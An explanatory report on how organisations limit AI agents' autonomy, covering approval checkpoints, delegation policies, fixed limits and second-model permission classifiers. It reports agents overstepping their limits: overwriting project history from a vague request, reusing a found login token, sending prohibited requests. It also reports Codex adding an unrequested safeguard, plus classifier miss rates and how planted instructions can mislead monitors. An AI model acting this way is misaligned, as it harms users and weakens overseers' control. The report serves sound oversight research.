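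The framework also covers the form that approval takes. A request should be short and make the risk clear, without burying the reviewer in logs. For a simple action, approving or rejecting may be enough. When the agent presents a complex plan, the reviewer may need to edit it, and for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because a low override rate or very short response times may mean that they are no longer paying attention. (Experiments on reviewers' attention bear on how far such checks can work.)

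IMDA recommends that the system deny an action when nobody answers a request for approval, or when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy. Robodebt's designers instead let the system proceed by default. Denial can also do harm, for example by leaving a benefit unpaid, so the organisation still needs someone to handle the delayed cases.

IMDA prefers building limits into the software over writing them in a prompt, because an agent may forget or bypass an instruction. Its advice reflects current practice among the companies it consulted. Its case studies, mostly companies' descriptions of their own systems, show how organisations can arrange checkpoints but do not measure how much harm the checkpoints prevent.

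### Prescriptions in Utah

Health regulators have traditionally reserved prescribing for licensed professionals. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions, but not start a patient on a new drug. Politico reported at the launch that the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. The system was to pass a case to a doctor whenever it was uncertain.

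Doctors had to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine before the system could handle that class alone. The state set the boundary by class and moved it as evidence came in, rather than relying only on the system's confidence in a single case.

The 250-renewal review shows roughly how much risk the state accepted. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This assumes the doctors caught every error and that later patients resembled the early ones. A dangerous interaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably not appear among the first 250. Excluding the riskiest medicines makes sense because a short review can't establish the very low error rates they would need.

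Passing uncertain cases to a doctor is useful only if the system can identify them. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine, their answers may still seem complete and consistent, and the system may have no reason to flag the renewal.

### Wealth checks at a bank

FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, also addressed AI agents in its 2026 annual oversight report. It warned that agents might act without human validation and approval, or beyond the authority the user intended. It suggested that firms consider where a person should oversee agents and how to record the agents' actions. The report did not create new rules, but firms' existing duties to supervise their business apply whether they use staff or software.

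IMDA's framework describes how Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, leaves final decisions to people. The bank must establish where its customers' wealth came from, so its agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo explaining the source. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. None can accept a customer or make a credit decision. People check the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the income documents, and give the final approval.

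The early check matters because an agent can settle questions in the memo before the approver reads it. If the agent ignores the mortgage and treats the sale price of a house as the customer's profit, the memo may give a well-argued explanation of money the customer never had. A reviewer can correct this by comparing the figures with the documents, but one who reads only the finished memo may be relying on it as heavily as the lenders relied on SCHUFA's score. The published description includes no error rates or figures for how often reviewers change a memo, so it doesn't show which kind of review is more common.

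### Moffatt v Air Canada

An organisation is also responsible for what its system tells people. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and claimed the reduction afterwards, but the airline refused.

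In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

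The decision does not bind other courts or make a company liable for every error its software makes. Moffatt had to show that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Testing a chatbot and correcting known mistakes would strengthen a company's position, but under this reasoning no company could avoid liability by blaming the chatbot.

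Gray and Lethaby report that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on how to comply with consumer law when using AI agents.

In the invoice case, the agent could create a problem for the company without making a payment. Suppose it writes to the supplier, "We accept the new prices and will pay £5,400 on Friday." Whether that message binds the company would depend on contract law and on what authority the company appeared to give the agent, a question *Moffatt* did not decide. But the supplier may ship its next order because of the message, and the company would then have to argue about a promise no employee made. A rule that blocks payments above the order total would not stop the email, so the company needs a separate limit on what the agent may promise.

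## How an organisation sets the boundary

Where the law leaves the choice open, as it largely does for the £5,400 invoice, an organisation has to decide whether the task needs an agent, which decisions the agent may make, and what the written policy will require.

### Does the task need an agent?

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, describe two common mistakes. A team may build an agent where ordinary software or a single call to a language model would have been enough, or it may build a justified agent and leave its powers implicit in prompts and settings. To prevent needless agents, they propose the Agency Justification Record, a short document that the team completes before choosing a design. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

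1. Open-ended structure: nobody can reliably list the steps, or their order, in advance.
2. Unstructured context: the work depends on interpreting ordinary language or ambiguous records.
3. Actions across systems: the work involves checking or updating other systems, not only writing text.
4. Evaluable progress: someone can see that the work is going wrong before it does harm.
5. Bounded risk: the team can contain the harm, for example through approvals, reversible actions or spending limits.
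6. Advantage over the baseline: the team states beforehand how much better than the present process the agent must be, and how it will measure this.

Any of these conditions rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents because the design looks neat rather than because of a demonstrated gain.

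Arora and colleagues illustrate the record with two examples. In one, a hospital uses a coordinating agent and three others to prepare patients for discharge. One of the three reconciles medication lists, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and the third drafts the patient's instructions. This system meets all six criteria. The steps vary between patients, the notes and insurers' letters are in ordinary language, and the work spans several systems. Staff can see whether the medication lists agree, and a clinician must sign before anything becomes final. The team also commits to testing whether the system reduces discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

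The other example is an agent that reads programmers' proposed changes and comments on breaches of style rules. Arora and colleagues reject it in favour of a prompted model inside a fixed process, because the steps are largely known, the rules are explicit, the agent only reads from one place, and the projected gain is small. They do so even though its progress is easy to evaluate and its comments are reversible. They would keep the record of the rejected proposal so that people can later see why the simpler design was chosen.

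Committing to a threshold in advance allows evidence to overturn the decision to use an agent, but 90 episodes may be too few to show whether the agent works. Suppose medication errors affect 20% of discharges, or 18 in 90. A 20% reduction would leave 14 or 15, but chance alone typically moves the count by about four either way, so the hospital could easily accept an agent that doesn't reduce errors or reject one that does.

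The condition about high-stakes actions is also hard to apply as written. Sending a patient home is high-stakes, yet the hospital agent meets the condition because its policy forbids it to sign the discharge order. The condition makes sense if it covers only actions the agent would take by itself. A team can then often meet it by removing one action instead of abandoning the agent.

In the accounts department, the 2% rule handles most invoices well enough that they don't need an agent. An agent is better suited to the queue of exceptions, because resolving those means reading emails and searching several systems in an order nobody can set in advance. The department could require that, over 300 queued invoices, the agent halve the clerks' time per invoice without increasing the number of wrong payments. Because payments are hard to reverse, the record supports an agent that investigates and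 drafts, and at most pays trivial differences on its own.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Even when using an agent is justified, its decisions don't all need the same treatment. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, sorts them by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer is from the data, and risk is the consequence of getting it wrong. The briefing is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than fifty agents in early 2026.

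| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Arrangement | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, with a person watching for patterns | Turning a marketer's request into a list of customers |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within limits, with people handling exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI produces options and people choose | Ideas for marketing campaigns |
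| Strategic | High | High | People decide, using the AI's analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and they use this constraint to decide which customer service decisions to automate and which need a person. AI agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. No language model can be guaranteed never to misquote a price, but a company can come close to that standard by having fixed software insert the price from the billing system and by sending disputed charges to a person. The briefing gives no error rates, and some resolved questions may still have received wrong answers.

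MIT CISR divides each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the result. If an invoice agent has already accepted an email as proof of the price, the manager who approves the payment controls the action but not the framing.

A decision's place in the matrix can change. One NZ's marketing teams began by asking agents for ideas and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns, which raises the risk. In the invoice example, the right price is ambiguous before anyone searches the records. If the agent finds an approved amendment to the order, the price becomes clear, but whether to dispute £400 with the supplier is still a matter of judgement. The department should therefore sort individual decisions rather than whole invoices.

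Neither axis covers authority, since a decision can be clear and low-stakes and still be someone else's to make. One NZ addresses this by requiring a named business owner for every agent it deploys. The chief financial officer owned its financial reconciliation agent, and a finance leader in the AI team managed the agent day to day.

### What the policy contains

For an agent that passes the justification test, Arora and colleagues propose an Agentic Delegation Policy. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, information, coordination with people and other agents, safety checks, and later changes. They divide actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions on its own, must propose advisory actions and wait for approval, and may never take prohibited actions, even if told to. For example, the hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft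 discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may not send them to the patient.

The policy also needs stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, a deadline or a level of uncertainty at which the agent must give up control. The hospital agent stops if chart data are still missing after two hours. Arora and colleagues observe that telling a system to keep trying is itself a decision about what it should do, and that omitting stop conditions often leads to runaway behaviour.

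The section on information lists the sources the agent may trust, which source takes precedence when they conflict, and what the agent may remember afterwards. The section on coordination covers when the agent must ask, hand over or escalate. If the hospital's medication and insurance agents produce conflicting results, the coordinating agent must pass the conflict to a clinician.

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, assigns ownership of this document to the manager responsible for the workflow, who is closest to the consequences. Technical staff supply evidence of what the agent can do, and legal, risk and security staff review the terms. A senior business owner then approves the level of autonomy before the agent can change records or contact anyone outside the organisation.

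Holmström insists on a written record because software design can give an agent authority that nobody decided to grant. If an agent drafts replies on the same screen as the send button, busy staff may start sending its drafts unread. In his example, an agent that answers billing questions may send a standard reply about an invoice's status only if the ledger entry matches, the wording is approved and no escalation trigger is present. The triggers include contradictory records, signs of fraud, a mention of hardship and repeated complaints. The agent may never waive a charge, even if that option is on the same screen, because being able to take an action does not authorise the agent to take it.

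His three tiers classify individual actions, while those of Arora and colleagues describe how independently an agent runs a workflow. The agent may advise, act under set conditions, or complete a class of routine cases alone. Classifying individual actions is safer for the invoice agent, because the company may trust it to search the records but not to pay.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and agents, adds a register of everything the team has delegated, with the tier, the reason and the results so far. Holmström requires no such paperwork for brainstorming or for one-off drafts that a person substantially reviews. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "complexity floor", below which the overhead of formal delegation can exceed the value of the task.

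### The delegation envelope

Fixed tiers do not cover actions that are acceptable only when the agent is sure enough. For these, Armesto and Kolb define the delegation envelope with a probability. An action a lies inside it if

Pr(meaning, evidence, procedure and authority are all in order for a) ≥ α(R(a)),

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. A company could derive α from the costs of errors and questions, as in the threshold rule.

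They illustrate the envelope with an employee who asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent must first establish who is travelling and when the meeting starts. It may rely only on the current travel policy, the current booking record, the approved employee profile, and seat information less than 15 minutes old. It must follow a set sequence of steps and release any fare it has reserved if no one answers its questions. It may reserve a fare and draft a notification on its own only for domestic trips in the same cabin, when the new fare is at most $200 higher. It asks a person when the increase is close to that cap, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

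If the agent is 97% sure of each of the four conditions and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 89%. Suppose the company requires 80% for a reservation that it can cancel free of charge and 99% for a non-refundable ticket, because buying has more serious consequences. The agent should then reserve the fare and ask before buying.

Treating permission as one factor in an overall probability is risky, because an agent that was certain of everything else could reserve the fare with only an 80% chance of being allowed to. Armesto and Kolb also define a stricter envelope in which each condition either holds or does not. That version works better for permission, because software can check a person's role and a $200 cap exactly.

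They also propose testing whether the envelope stays the same when someone rewords the policy without changing its meaning. If "at most $200 more" and "an increase of up to $200" lead to different bookings, the boundary depends on phrasing that nobody intended to matter.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The accounts department can combine these elements in a two-part policy. The first part sets the general terms.

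| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | For each invoice that the 2% rule queues, find out why the price differs and prepare a payment, a dispute or a question |
| Owner | The accounts manager, by name; the finance director approves any new power |
| Access | Read orders, price lists, the approval register and the purchasing team's shared inbox; write drafts and messages to staff |
| Payment | Release an invoice alone only if the difference is £10 or less, up to £500 of differences a month in total |
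| Trusted sources | An approved order amendment, then a signed price list; emails are leads to check |
| Stop conditions | Three failed searches, an unclear payment result, a request to change bank details, or any sign of fraud |
| Escalation | Questions of fact go to the buyer, approvals to the person in the register, and suspected fraud to the finance director |
| No answer | After two working days, ask the deputy; until someone answers, do not pay |

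The second part covers the five kinds of uncertainty.

| Kind | May settle alone | Must ask | Must never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Read "sort out" as "investigate and recommend" | Whether to pay or dispute, unless a standing instruction covers it | Treat a vague request as permission to pay or to make a promise |
| Evidence | Which order an invoice belongs to, and whether a signed price list covers it | Which price applies when trusted sources conflict or only an email supports it | Accept the supplier's own message as proof, or search private inboxes |
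| Procedure | The order of searches, and which approved form to use | Whether to use a method that the accounts manual does not describe | Amend an order, split a payment or borrow a login |
| Authority | Who may approve an increase, according to the register | Approval for any difference above £10 or beyond the monthly cap | Approve its own draft, or treat another agent's message as approval |
| Effects | Whether a payment would close the order, by checking a draft | Whether to proceed if the payment would set the price of later orders | Repeat a payment whose result is unclear, or change bank details |

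Under this policy, the agent matches the £5,400 invoice to its order and finds the email about new prices. The email doesn't name an order, and no amendment or price list supports it. The agent asks the buyer whether the email covers this order, and the buyer confirms that it does. Under the register, buyers may accept increases of up to 5%, so an 8% rise needs the purchasing manager's approval. The agent sends her the invoice, the email and the buyer's reply, and asks whether to accept £5,400 or to pay £5,000 and dispute the rest. If she accepts, the buyer amends the order and the invoice can be paid under the old 2% rule. The agent's two questions cost about £10, and it never had the power to pay the extra £400.

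The £10 allowance follows from the threshold rule, and the monthly cap limits the loss to £6,000 a year even if every such payment is wrong.

The policy has weaknesses. If the register is out of date, the agent will confidently ask the wrong person. Refusing to accept emails as proof will delay some legitimate payments, and a two-day wait may incur a late fee. Adding rules for every exception would be of limited help because, as Armesto and Kolb warn, too much specification can make a system unusable or shift the work to reviewers. The prohibitions also need software to enforce them.

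### Rival criteria

This policy sets the boundary mainly by the consequences of an action and whether anyone can undo it. Other approaches give more weight to ambiguity (as the MIT CISR matrix does), how easily someone can check the work, or what the agent has shown it can do.

*How much can you delegate to agents?*, from the software company PostHog, sets the boundary by how easy the work is to check and how hard a mistake is to undo. An agent can run unattended only when the work is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. If the work is easy to check but mistakes are hard to undo, the agent can do all of it, with a safety check before the result takes effect. If the work is hard to check but mistakes are easy to undo, the agent can produce a draft for a person to review. If the work is hard to check and mistakes are hard to undo, the agent should only assist.

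A PostHog engineer used an agent to rewrite the program that interprets customers' database queries. He barely read the code, because software could test the results. But an error could have affected every query, so the company first ran the new program in shadow mode, where its results did not reach customers, and then switched over in stages. Tomašev and colleagues also make delegation depend on checking. They would split work that nobody can verify precisely into smaller pieces until somebody can verify them.

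An agent that is wrong 20% of the time should have less freedom than one that is wrong 1% of the time on the same task, so PostHog goes too far in claiming that the right level of delegation has nothing to do with the model. PostHog itself expects better models to check more of the work that now needs human judgement. Its warning still applies to managers who loosen controls because a new model is generally better. Holmström likewise asks for reliable performance in the particular workflow and considers a capable agent with no written limits the most dangerous combination.

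These criteria can give different answers. Suppose an organisation is deciding whether an agent should pay a supplier's monthly statement, which comes to £50,000 after credit notes. The supplier writes its credit notes in formats that fixed software cannot read, but the agent has reconciled 2,000 such statements without a known error.

| Criterion | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Each credit note gives an amount and an invoice number, so the data determine the answer | Pay within set limits |
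| Reversibility | The company may not recover a wrong payment | Ask a person first |
| Ease of checking | Software can test the total and trace each credit note | Pay after an automatic check |
| Demonstrated capability | 2,000 statements without a known error | Pay alone |

Arora and colleagues set a condition against irreversible or high-stakes actions, which could rule out using an agent at all. MIT CISR, by contrast, would automate a costly decision if its logic is clear.

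The criteria conflict because each measures a different part of the problem. Consequences determine how much harm an error does, a track record indicates how often errors happen, and checking determines how many get through. Even after 2,000 clean statements, the true error rate could be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. If an error costs £10,000 on average, the expected loss could be £15 per statement. A review costs £5, so the record alone does not justify skipping it. An automatic check that catches nine errors in ten would cut the expected loss to £1.50. The agent could then pay without asking, if it had the authority.

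That answer comes from arithmetic on invented figures, and the published frameworks have no stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues developed their two documents in consultation with two senior practitioners, MIT CISR relied on interviews with executives, and PostHog described its own practice. None of them reports a trial comparing wrong actions, needless questions and staff hours across similar teams with different policies.

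### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

All of these frameworks assume that an agent should have some limits. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defends that assumption and describes five levels of agent. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The invoice agent is at the fourth level, where people still decide which functions exist.

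The researchers collected claims about agents from products, surveys and earlier research, and examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, grow with autonomy. So do risks to privacy, safety and security, and an agent that can create and run any code might override the controls on it. The researchers found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so they favour systems that leave people some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

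The argument depends on the definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include a coding agent working on harmless test files. Their text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code beyond predefined constraints. On that definition, the coding agent is only partly autonomous as long as its constraints hold, so the central question is whether people can build limits that the agent cannot remove. The analysis is also qualitative, identifying risks that increase with autonomy but not measuring them against the benefits.

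Critics of tight limits reply that leaving autonomy unused has drawbacks. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, its coding agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer errors to correct.

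Oversight also takes reviewers' time away from riskier work (*Minimal Oversight*, 2026), and effective oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

A simple model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how both sides can be right. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, r the cost of a review, and H the expected harm from an unreviewed action. Errors spread, because later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked, and β measures how strongly. If reviewed actions do no harm, the average cost per action is

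(1 − a)r + aH(1 + βa),

which is lowest at a = (r − H)/(2βH) when that value lies between 0 and 1. Take β = 1.5 and a review cost of £5. If the expected harm is £1.50, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. At £4, the share falls to 8%, and at £5 or more, people should review everything. Below £1.25, however, the formula favours no review at all. The model therefore supports strict limits on harmful actions but not a ban on unreviewed work, and its results depend on a value of β that few organisations could measure.

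More autonomy does not always improve results. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). They tested agents in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. Firms further from the final customer did better with more autonomous agents, while those closer did worse.

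### What people want to delegate

An organisation may also need to know what its customers and staff will accept. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life with five scenarios apiece. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

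| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Across all areas, only 15.0% of answers favoured handing over the entire task, and 16.0% handing over none of it. On a five-point scale, participants gave AI agents working alone an average trust score of 3.02, compared with 3.41 for human workers and 3.43 for teams of people and AI. Participants wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy did not predict the answers once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

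The risk and ambiguity frameworks do not account for this fear of losing something worthwhile. For example, an agent might plan a holiday cheaply, correctly and reversibly for someone who would have enjoyed planning it themselves.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. For example, one participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but get approval before confirming one. The written answers only partly support this conclusion. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. People may take such control for granted or not think about it until something goes wrong.

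The survey measured reactions to hypothetical agents, and 62% of the participants already had a positive attitude to AI. It does not show which arrangements work well or what people would choose after an agent had made an expensive mistake. Even so, the split over personal finance suggests that a company offering agents to customers would displease many of them with a single setting. A limit that each customer can lower would suit both those who want to hand over their bills and those who want to approve every payment.

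## Who checks an action before it runs

The invoice agent may still attempt something its policy forbids, so the company needs a check before the agent's actions take effect. That check can be a fixed limit in the software, a second AI model, or a person.

| Check | How it decides | What it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Compares the action with a rule written in advance | Amounts, roles, destinations and anything else that software can test exactly | Cases nobody listed, and whether a vague request covers the action |
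| Second model | Compares the proposed action with what the user asked for | Large numbers of varied actions | Unclear consent, and effects that the text does not reveal |
| Person | Applies knowledge of the business and the authority to decide | Preferences, exceptions and new permissions | Long runs of mostly harmless requests |

### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "never pay more than the order total" is one part of the model's input, along with the manager's request, the supplier's email and the results of earlier steps, any of which can outweigh it. A limit in the payment system applies later, to the payment request itself. If the agent's account cannot release more than £10 above an order, the system rejects the £5,400 payment regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

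The limit must also cover ways of getting around it, such as amending the order. The payment system must accept approval only from the purchasing manager's own login. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the rule by typing "approved by purchasing" into a form.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested how far coding agents follow written rules by giving four of them a 278-word rules file, of the kind programmers leave in a project folder for agents to read. Two of the rules conflicted by accident. One required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the safeguard where the task had not asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri considers Codex's reading of the file defensible, so the problem was that different agents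 acted differently on the same sentence.

Dhuri also put a gate, a filter with no AI model in it, between three of the agents and a stand-in for an outside service. In 5 of 90 steps, an agent sent requests that the gate's list prohibited, and the gate blocked all of them. Three of those steps came from runs without the rules file and two from runs with it, which is too few to show whether the file reduced the attempts. Because of an error in his script, Dhuri never ran either group without the gate. The rules file may have helped with one agent, which used a login token it had found. It did so in all five runs without the file, but tried only once in the five runs with it, and the gate blocked that attempt. Written instructions are therefore still worth having, because they may reduce the number of attempts that a limit has to stop.

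Fixed limits also make agents less productive. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under limits the operating system enforced. The strictest version allowed connections only to listed sites, made most files read-only and removed administrator powers. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the limits prohibited.

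The agents in this test did not know about the limits, so they saw them as ordinary errors. Many of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or ended in a wrong solution. Some of these failures may be avoidable if the error message explains the limit. For example, an agent has a reason to stop and ask if a payment system returns "above your limit, needs the purchasing manager's approval", but may try another way if it returns only "payment failed".

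### What a fixed limit cannot judge

A designer can write a limit only for something software can test. Dhuri points out that his gate worked because he could list every prohibited request in advance. Nobody can write such a list for "sort out this invoice", because no field in a payment request shows whether the manager meant "pay it".

Permission can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that an employee may issue while a delegation is active but not after someone has withdrawn it. A fixed rule can handle this if the company records the withdrawal in a database, but not if the manager has only written to the team, "Please hold off on anything for this supplier until I'm back."

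The same command can also have different effects in different places. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project folder it deletes only the temporary files, but in another it deletes the program's source code, because a file in each folder defines what the "clean" step deletes. A rule that checks only the command's wording treats both cases alike. Similarly, "release batch 14" could pay one supplier or two hundred, depending on what is in the batch.

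### Claude Code's auto mode

Before an agent acts, a second model can check whether the user's request covers the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a check, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead.

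1. Some actions pass without review. Searching and reading files changes nothing, and programmers can reverse edits inside the project folder using the project's record of changes.
2. A fast filter judges the rest. The classifier gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
3. A slower check examines only what the filter flagged. The classifier receives the same input but reasons before it answers.
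4. If the slower check also objects, the action does not run. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Repeated refusals bring in the user. If the agent is running with no user present, the program ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes its search results because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions.

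This design limits what the classifier can check. In the invoice case, it would receive "sort out this invoice" and a proposed payment of £5,400, but not the email about new prices. It could detect that the manager never mentioned paying, but not whether £5,400 was the agreed price, so someone or something else would have to check the evidence.

An organisation can also tell the classifier which of its systems to trust. By default, Anthropic includes only the agent's working folder and the code repositories already linked to it, so the classifier blocks uploads to the organisation's other systems until someone adds them to the settings.

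### What the classifier gets wrong

Anthropic published its first measurements in March 2026. They covered ordinary actions from its employees' use of the agent, real cases in which the agent had tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and data-leak attempts that the company generated for the test.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 cases) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
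| Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check cleared about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the filter had flagged. It also let through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 in sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

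Even a 0.4% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when real overreach is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them overreach. The classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. If every block went to the user, most interruptions would be pointless. If the agent is instead sent back to find another route, a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry.

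In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The same error could occur in an accounts department if a manager accepted a £40 increase last week and the classifier treated that as permission for a £400 increase today. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

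### Independent tests of second models

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests where it is hard to judge what the user has consented to. They wrote 128 prompts about four jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Many prompts were vague, and things the user had authorised the agent to change sat next to similar things that belonged to someone else. The researchers examined all 253 of the agent's attempts to change something.

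Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). Of these, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which the classifier does not review. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%), and it blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without the check and only 32.8% with it.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates do not contradict the 17%, because their prompts were deliberately difficult and Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They tested an early 2026 version with one model, and another Claude model judged most of the actions. Still, the results show that the miss rate depends strongly on the work. A company whose managers write "sort out this invoice" cannot assume that its own checker will miss only 17%. It also has to consider that edits a programmer could easily reverse are less harmless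 in a shared spreadsheet of purchase orders.

Second models judge actions much better when the permission is written down, as Pochampally also found for agents deciding when to ask. Jing and colleagues gave eight reviewing systems a policy, a proposed operation and evidence about who had authorised it. Each operation appeared in four versions, two permitted and two forbidden, so a reviewer could not succeed by always refusing refunds. Two of the systems judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, Qwen3Guard, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Its makers built it to detect harmful content, and an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

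Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, and it wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. They then required a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, to agree before any request could proceed. This removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 of the 767 lawful requests. Safeguard had been one of the two systems with a perfect score on the other test, so its good result on one kind of rule did not carry over to another.

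A high number of blocked actions can also be misleading. In one arrangement, a smaller model gave answers that the software could not interpret in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, depending on the run. Each unusable answer stopped the operation, so the number of forbidden operations prevented would, alone, have made the reviewer look effective. An organisation should record whether each block was a decision or a technical failure.

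Wu and colleagues studied harm that the wording of a command does not reveal. In 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Without any check, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% did, but the researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own. Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changed and gives a second model a short report. If that model rejects the changes, Caper discards them. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the second model had to predict the changes without a report, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

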